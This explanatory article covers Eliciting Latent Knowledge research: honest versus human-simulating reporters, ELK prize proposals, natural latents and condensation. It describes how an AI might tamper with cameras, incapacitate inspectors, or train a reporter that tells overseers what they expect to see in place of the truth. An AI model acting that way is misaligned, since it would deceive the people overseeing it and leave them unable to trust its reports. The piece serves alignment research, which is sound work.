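
| Theft | Tampering | Camera shows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | diamond | 0.005 |
| yes | no | empty pedestal | 0.095 |
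| no | yes | diamond | 0.045 |
| no | no | diamond | 0.855 |

If the owner sees the diamond on the video, she can rule out the second row. The other three rows have a total probability of 0.905, including 0.005 for theft, so her credence in a theft falls from 10% to about 0.55%. Her reasoning is correct given what she knows, but the predictor may have much more information. To predict the video after a complicated sequence of actions, it may have inferred that a switch will replace the live video with a recording and that a thief will then carry the diamond away. It could assign a 99% probability to the diamond being gone and still correctly predict a video that shows it.

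Extra cameras and human inspectors might help for a while. But Christiano and colleagues want to avoid a contest in which people keep adding sensors and an increasingly capable AI keeps finding plans that fool them. In the worst case, the AI could incapacitate the inspectors and write their reports itself.

### Two reporters with the same score

Their alternative is to question the predictor. They imagine adding a second output, called the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The simplest way to train a reporter is to reward it for matching people's answers, using only cases where they are sure, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases.

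To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the owner each reason with a Bayesian network. The predictor's network has nodes for the actions and the video, plus any number of other nodes, which might represent anything from the diamond's presence to the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the actions and the first part of the video to their actual values and infers the rest. The owner's network has different nodes. One might be the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country".

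A reporter called the direct translator computes the value of each of the owner's nodes from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, and each node's value is whatever is at that point. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond, checks whether they are inside the vault, and answers accordingly.

Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes the actions and the video from the predictor, feeds them into a copy of the owner's network, and reports what she would conclude. It does not use anything else that the predictor has inferred.

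| Situation | Predictor's credence in theft | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, and the owner can follow every action | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Theft in full view of the camera | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Theft behind a tampered camera | 99% | 99% | 0.55% |

Only the first two situations can be in the training data, because nobody could supply the right answer for the third. The two reporters therefore get the same score, so training does not favour the honest one. Carelessly chosen training data would favour the simulator. Among 1,000 videos chosen at random, people would have labelled about five as safe despite a hidden theft. The simulator would score higher than the translator because its answers would match those five wrong labels.

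### An assumption that nobody takes literally

Christiano and colleagues expect a real AI's thinking to be messier than a Bayesian network, with rules of thumb, different models for different situations, and perhaps some learning as it runs. They assume a Bayesian network mainly because an AI that uses one is possible. They want a training method that works on any possible predictor, so they reject a method that fails on even one, however unlikely that predictor is. Because the network is a test case, the assumption doesn't rely on the argument that capable agents become coherent.

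The test case remains possible despite the amount of computation exact inference requires. A predictor that only approximates exact inference could still keep track of the diamond, and the simulator only has to reason roughly as well as the owner does.

They also think a real AI will probably do something like inference in a Bayesian network some of the time, so a good method would have to deal with this difficulty along with others. Finally, they argue that messiness shouldn't make honesty easier. It is clear what an honest reporter would do with a Bayesian network, so it would be strange if a method worked on every messy AI but failed on a tidy one. They allow that messiness might postpone the problem. A method that breaks down on networks with more than a billion parameters might work on a messy AI with up to a trillion, because most of its parameters wouldn't belong to a single model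 of the world.

This last argument is the weakest. An AI that has learned from human writing may have picked up human concepts, which could make the translator easier to find than in a tidy network trained only on video. That wouldn't be enough for a method that has to work in every case, but it affects how likely the method is to fail in practice.

In the published comments, one reader noted that the report defends the assumption that AIs reason with Bayesian networks, but not the assumption that people do. The researchers replied that beings who reason this way are possible, and that a method for protecting what they value should work for them too. The researchers also said they knew of no concrete model of human reasoning to which their arguments didn't apply.

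The reader then asked whether a Bayesian network could be the worst case, since a method might work for people who use networks and fail for real people. The researchers had not meant it as the worst case. They work by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation where it fails, and the network was the situation the breaker chose. If the builder finds a method that can handle it, the breaker can try something else, such as an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences and makes deductions from them. The builder may also use human abilities that a fixed network leaves out, such as learning from experiments.

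Another reader objected to the worst-case standard and preferred to rank methods by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that relies on a helpful fact about today's AIs could suddenly stop working as AIs improve, leaving too little time to develop another. A ranking would be more useful to someone who has to choose a method soon, but it would require estimates of how likely an AI is to think in different ways, and nobody has good ones.

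### Failures carry over better than successes

If a method fails even once on a predictor that uses a Bayesian network, it is not guaranteed to work in general, but it could succeed there and still fail on other predictors.

Assuming that an AI uses a Bayesian network is safe for concluding that a method could fail, because that conclusion would stand even if no real AI ever used one. The assumption isn't safe for concluding that a method will work, because that conclusion might not hold for an AI that reasons differently. A counterexample also shows only that training might produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find.

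Several proposals show how a method could succeed on one kind of predictor and fail on another. In early 2022 Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, invited ideas for solving the problem. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One of the winners, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief blocks the camera's view by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the translator gives nearly the same answer for both, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" because the owner can no longer see the screen go up.

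A penalty for sudden switches could work if the predictor's internal state changes smoothly as the world does. But if the predictor stores sentences, a tiny change to its state, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to switch its answer suddenly too.

Other entrants suggested restricting the reporter to a small, fixed part of the predictor for each question. This might work for a predictor laid out like a map, where the state of the pedestal is always stored in the same place. It would fail for a predictor that lists facts in the order it infers them, since nobody could know in advance where the fact about the diamond would be.

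Christiano and colleagues also recognized that networks leave out a class of difficulties that arise if a predictor contains learned processes that build their own models or pursue their own goals. They were unsure whether the problem of matching two networks was 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

### When the best network has no diamond

One way to favour the translator is to improve the training data. People who tamper with the camera know what they did, so they can supply correct answers even when they fool everyone watching. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong.

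But suppose there are 100 weaknesses in the camera that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A more thorough simulator that used the same human network to check all 100 would pass the test. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

People could try to learn that fact with the help of AI assistants. However, training a network to predict well may take much less computation than explaining its knowledge to people. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes. An AI that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. For any given amount of computation, human understanding could therefore lag behind the predictor's.

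As a last resort, people could use training to search for the network that predicts best and adopt it as their own. This runs into ontology mismatch, where the two agents describe the world with different concepts. The best network may have no node for "diamond", or it may have a node with that label whose meaning has changed, which would be worse if nobody noticed. The owner could then predict every frame of the video without being able to say whether her diamond was safe.

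The easiest mismatch to imagine is an AI that thinks only about atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think it very likely, and they suspect a translation between the AI's concepts and ours would be relatively easy to find. An AI might also use more general concepts than ours, and make long-range predictions about society without considering what individual people want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, where the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and perhaps aren't anything we would recognize as concepts.

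In such a case it is unclear what a correct translation would be. They admit that they can't say in general what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both networks predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so one could translate from the AI's variables to reality and from there to the owner's. They also ask for correct answers only to clear questions. The reporter should report that the diamond is gone if a thief swaps it for a fake, but it doesn't need to determine whether it was theft if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years.

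### Penalizing the simulator

Since better data may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the two reporters work. The simulator must contain a copy of the owner's entire network, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary can get longer as the predictor grows. Suppose the owner's network takes a billion numbers to describe, and the dictionary needs one number for every thousand of the predictor's nodes. The translator is simpler if the predictor has 100 billion nodes, because the dictionary then takes 100 million numbers, but at 10 trillion nodes the dictionary takes 10 billion and the simulator is simpler.

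Penalizing computation is more promising. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to do its own inference. But the simulator needs to do only as much inference as the training questions require. A question about an encrypted message, for example, wouldn't separate the two reporters if neither could read the message. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't rule out a set of questions that would make simulation take too much computation, and leaves this as a problem for further research.

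"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding a reporter that can answer before the predictor has finished. If a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor works out that the theft will happen. The simulator has to wait until the predictor works out whether the owner will see the rip. But suppose a careful thief first makes the camera show the diamond permanently, and will go ahead only if nobody can find out. The predictor can tell early that the owner will never believe the diamond was stolen, but it may take longer to work out whether the thief takes it, so a dishonest reporter can answer first.

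Some entrants in the competition proposed rewarding answers that vary even when the video stays the same, as the translator's would. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could vary its answers at random. With the numbers above, it could report a theft in 0.55% of the videos that show the diamond, exactly as often as the owner would expect, regardless of which diamonds were missing.

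If they had to act without a solution, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This requires only one honest reporter, though it would stop working if training rewarded any of them for reporting tampering. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

### Natural latents

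All these methods search for a translation that may not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one must exist. The theorems on recovering an agent's model from its behaviour leave open whose variables the recovered model should use, and Levine presents this result as a first answer.

The theorem is about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, and two observations, X1 and X2. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, but they explain the observations with different latent variables. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

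- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X1 and X2 are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X2 alone.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation, meaning that each accounts for everything X1 and X2 have in common. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

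For example, let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's latent is the temperature. She can work it out from either region, and once she knows it, the details of one region give her no more information about the other. Real gases meet both conditions only approximately, but the proof is easier to follow if they hold exactly.

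1. Alice gets the same temperature from X1 as from X2. Bob agrees with her about the probabilities of X1 and X2, so by his model, too, the two results always match.
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, X1 and X2 are independent.
3. Suppose that value left two temperatures possible, 20°C and 21°C, with equal probability. The temperatures worked out from the two regions would then be independent and would differ half of the time, which contradicts step 1.
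4. Bob's latent must therefore determine the temperature, even if he has never thought about temperature.

The other half of the theorem follows because Bob is free to choose his latent. He could choose X1 itself, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, X1 must then determine it. Bob could also choose X2, so X2 must determine Alice's latent too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of ε_med, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

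ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, and leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Bob's latent is the coin's bias, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Alice's latent to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

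They give some reasons to expect agents to share many concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word could refer to. Researchers have also found many human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks. This evidence is encouraging for familiar concepts in current AIs, but the theorem would be more useful for safety if it also covered an AI that understands the vault better than its owner does.

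### A better predictor and a hidden theft

An AI that predicts better than people violates the assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the observations. Let X1 be the video and X2 what an inspector finds on opening the vault. After seeing the diamond on the video, the owner puts the probability that the inspector will find the pedestal empty at 0.55%. The AI, which understands the plan, puts it at 99%. The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but still assumes that the agents' predictions match.

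Wentworth and Lorell let the agents disagree about other observations, so one could apply the theorem to things that people predict as well as the AI does, such as two photographs of the diamond on an ordinary day. If the diamond's presence is natural over the photographs, the AI's latent for them must contain that information. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI will use the same latent when it predicts the results of a complicated plan, which is when the owner needs a translation.

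A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some fact that each of them determines. In the doctor's network, fever and cough are independent given infection, but a fever raises the probability of infection only to 0.64, so infection fails the redundancy condition. More evidence can help, because two large batches of laboratory tests might each settle whether the patient is infected, just as two batches of 500 rolls each give a good estimate of a die's bias.

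Even when the approximate theorem applies, its guarantee can fail to cover the dangerous cases. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and someone tampers with each independently with probability 0.05. Alice's latent is whether there was a theft. The two pictures are independent given this latent, so mediation holds exactly. Either picture alone reduces the uncertainty about a theft from 0.47 bits to 0.045 bits, so redundancy nearly holds. By the theorem, any latent Bob could use must determine whether there was a theft to within 0.09 bits.

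But Bob could meet this standard with a latent that is just the first camera's picture, which leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty. Someone who translated "the first camera shows the diamond" as "the diamond is there" would be wrong only when a theft coincided with tampering with that camera, which happens 0.5% of the time. A reporter is supposed to catch these cases, but they are so rare that they hardly affect an average measured in bits.

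The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it quickly. If Bob's latent were an encrypted record of the temperature, the temperature would be a function of that record, but Alice might have to break the cipher to learn the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

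### Condensation

Natural latents concern one shared variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends the idea to a whole system of concepts. In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski compares it to organizing the notebooks at an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

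Suppose answering questions about fluids takes 50 pages of notes, answering questions about animal populations takes another 30, and both also need the same 20 pages on differential equations. If each subject has its own notebook with a copy of the shared pages, a visitor who asks about both needs 120 pages. A single combined notebook reduces this to 100, but a visitor who asks only about fluids then needs 100 pages instead of 70. Putting the differential equations in a third notebook lets every visitor use the fewest pages. This shared notebook corresponds to a latent variable.

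In a perfect condensation, the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain, whichever questions the visitor asks. Eisenstat proved that two agents whose condensations come close to this for the same questions must have approximately matching concepts. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), each variable, taken together with the more general ones above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other agent's system, so single variables don't always match. A special case is the theorem that any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

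Perfect condensation also requires something like redundancy, because each observation that a latent contributes to must be enough on its own to determine that latent. Demski points out that even an approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The theory also assumes that both agents organize their knowledge around the same questions. If the owner wants to know where the diamond is, but the AI was trained only to predict what the camera will show, the AI may have no reason to keep a separate notebook about the diamond.

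### Translations that come too cheaply

Agreement with people's answers is weak evidence that a translation is correct. One response to the ELK report uses logic to explain why. A set of sentences doesn't determine what its words refer to, and by Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Similarly, a reporter trained only to match people's answers could find some interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes those answers true. It might, for instance, connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. Requiring the reporter to be a translator doesn't solve the problem, because it could still give words the wrong meanings.

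Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no nodes unrelated to the diamond, each with a 50% chance of matching the owner's answer about any given video. With ten training videos, about 1,000 of these nodes will match all her answers. With 30 videos, probably none will. But a dictionary can also combine nodes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that checks whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. Of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs, about 470 will still match all her answers by chance after 30 videos. Allowing more complicated dictionaries therefore means more videos are needed to rule out chance matches.

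Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty when they mapped algorithms onto neural networks with random weights. More data and simpler dictionaries can rule out accidental matches, but not the human simulator, which matches the owner's answers because it predicts them. A predictor that has learned about people may even contain a node for what the owner will believe. A reporter that translated this node as "the diamond is there" would have a very simple dictionary but would still be wrong whenever she was. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the related difficulty of distinguishing an AI's beliefs from its other representations.

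The logician suggests training the reporter on the judgments of experts who study the predictor's internal workings, and following each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears in training. An expert would then judge what a part of the predictor represents, as well as whether the final answer looks right. This depends on people becoming much better at interpreting neural networks, and the reporter would learn any systematic mistakes the experts made.

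Demski won a prize for proposing a test that uses interventions. Researchers ask the reporter a question, then make the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses the answer. They rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask the reporter further questions. If the reporter's answer depends on the node that represents the diamond's presence, removing the diamond should change both the predicted video and the prediction of what an inspector would find. If the answer depends only on the video, the smallest change might be to the video, and the prediction about the inspector could stay the same. The Alignment Research Center notes that the test makes most sense when the predictor performs inference in a Bayesian network, because it is then clear which nodes come after the changed one. With other predictors, researchers would first have to work out what to change and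 what to recompute.
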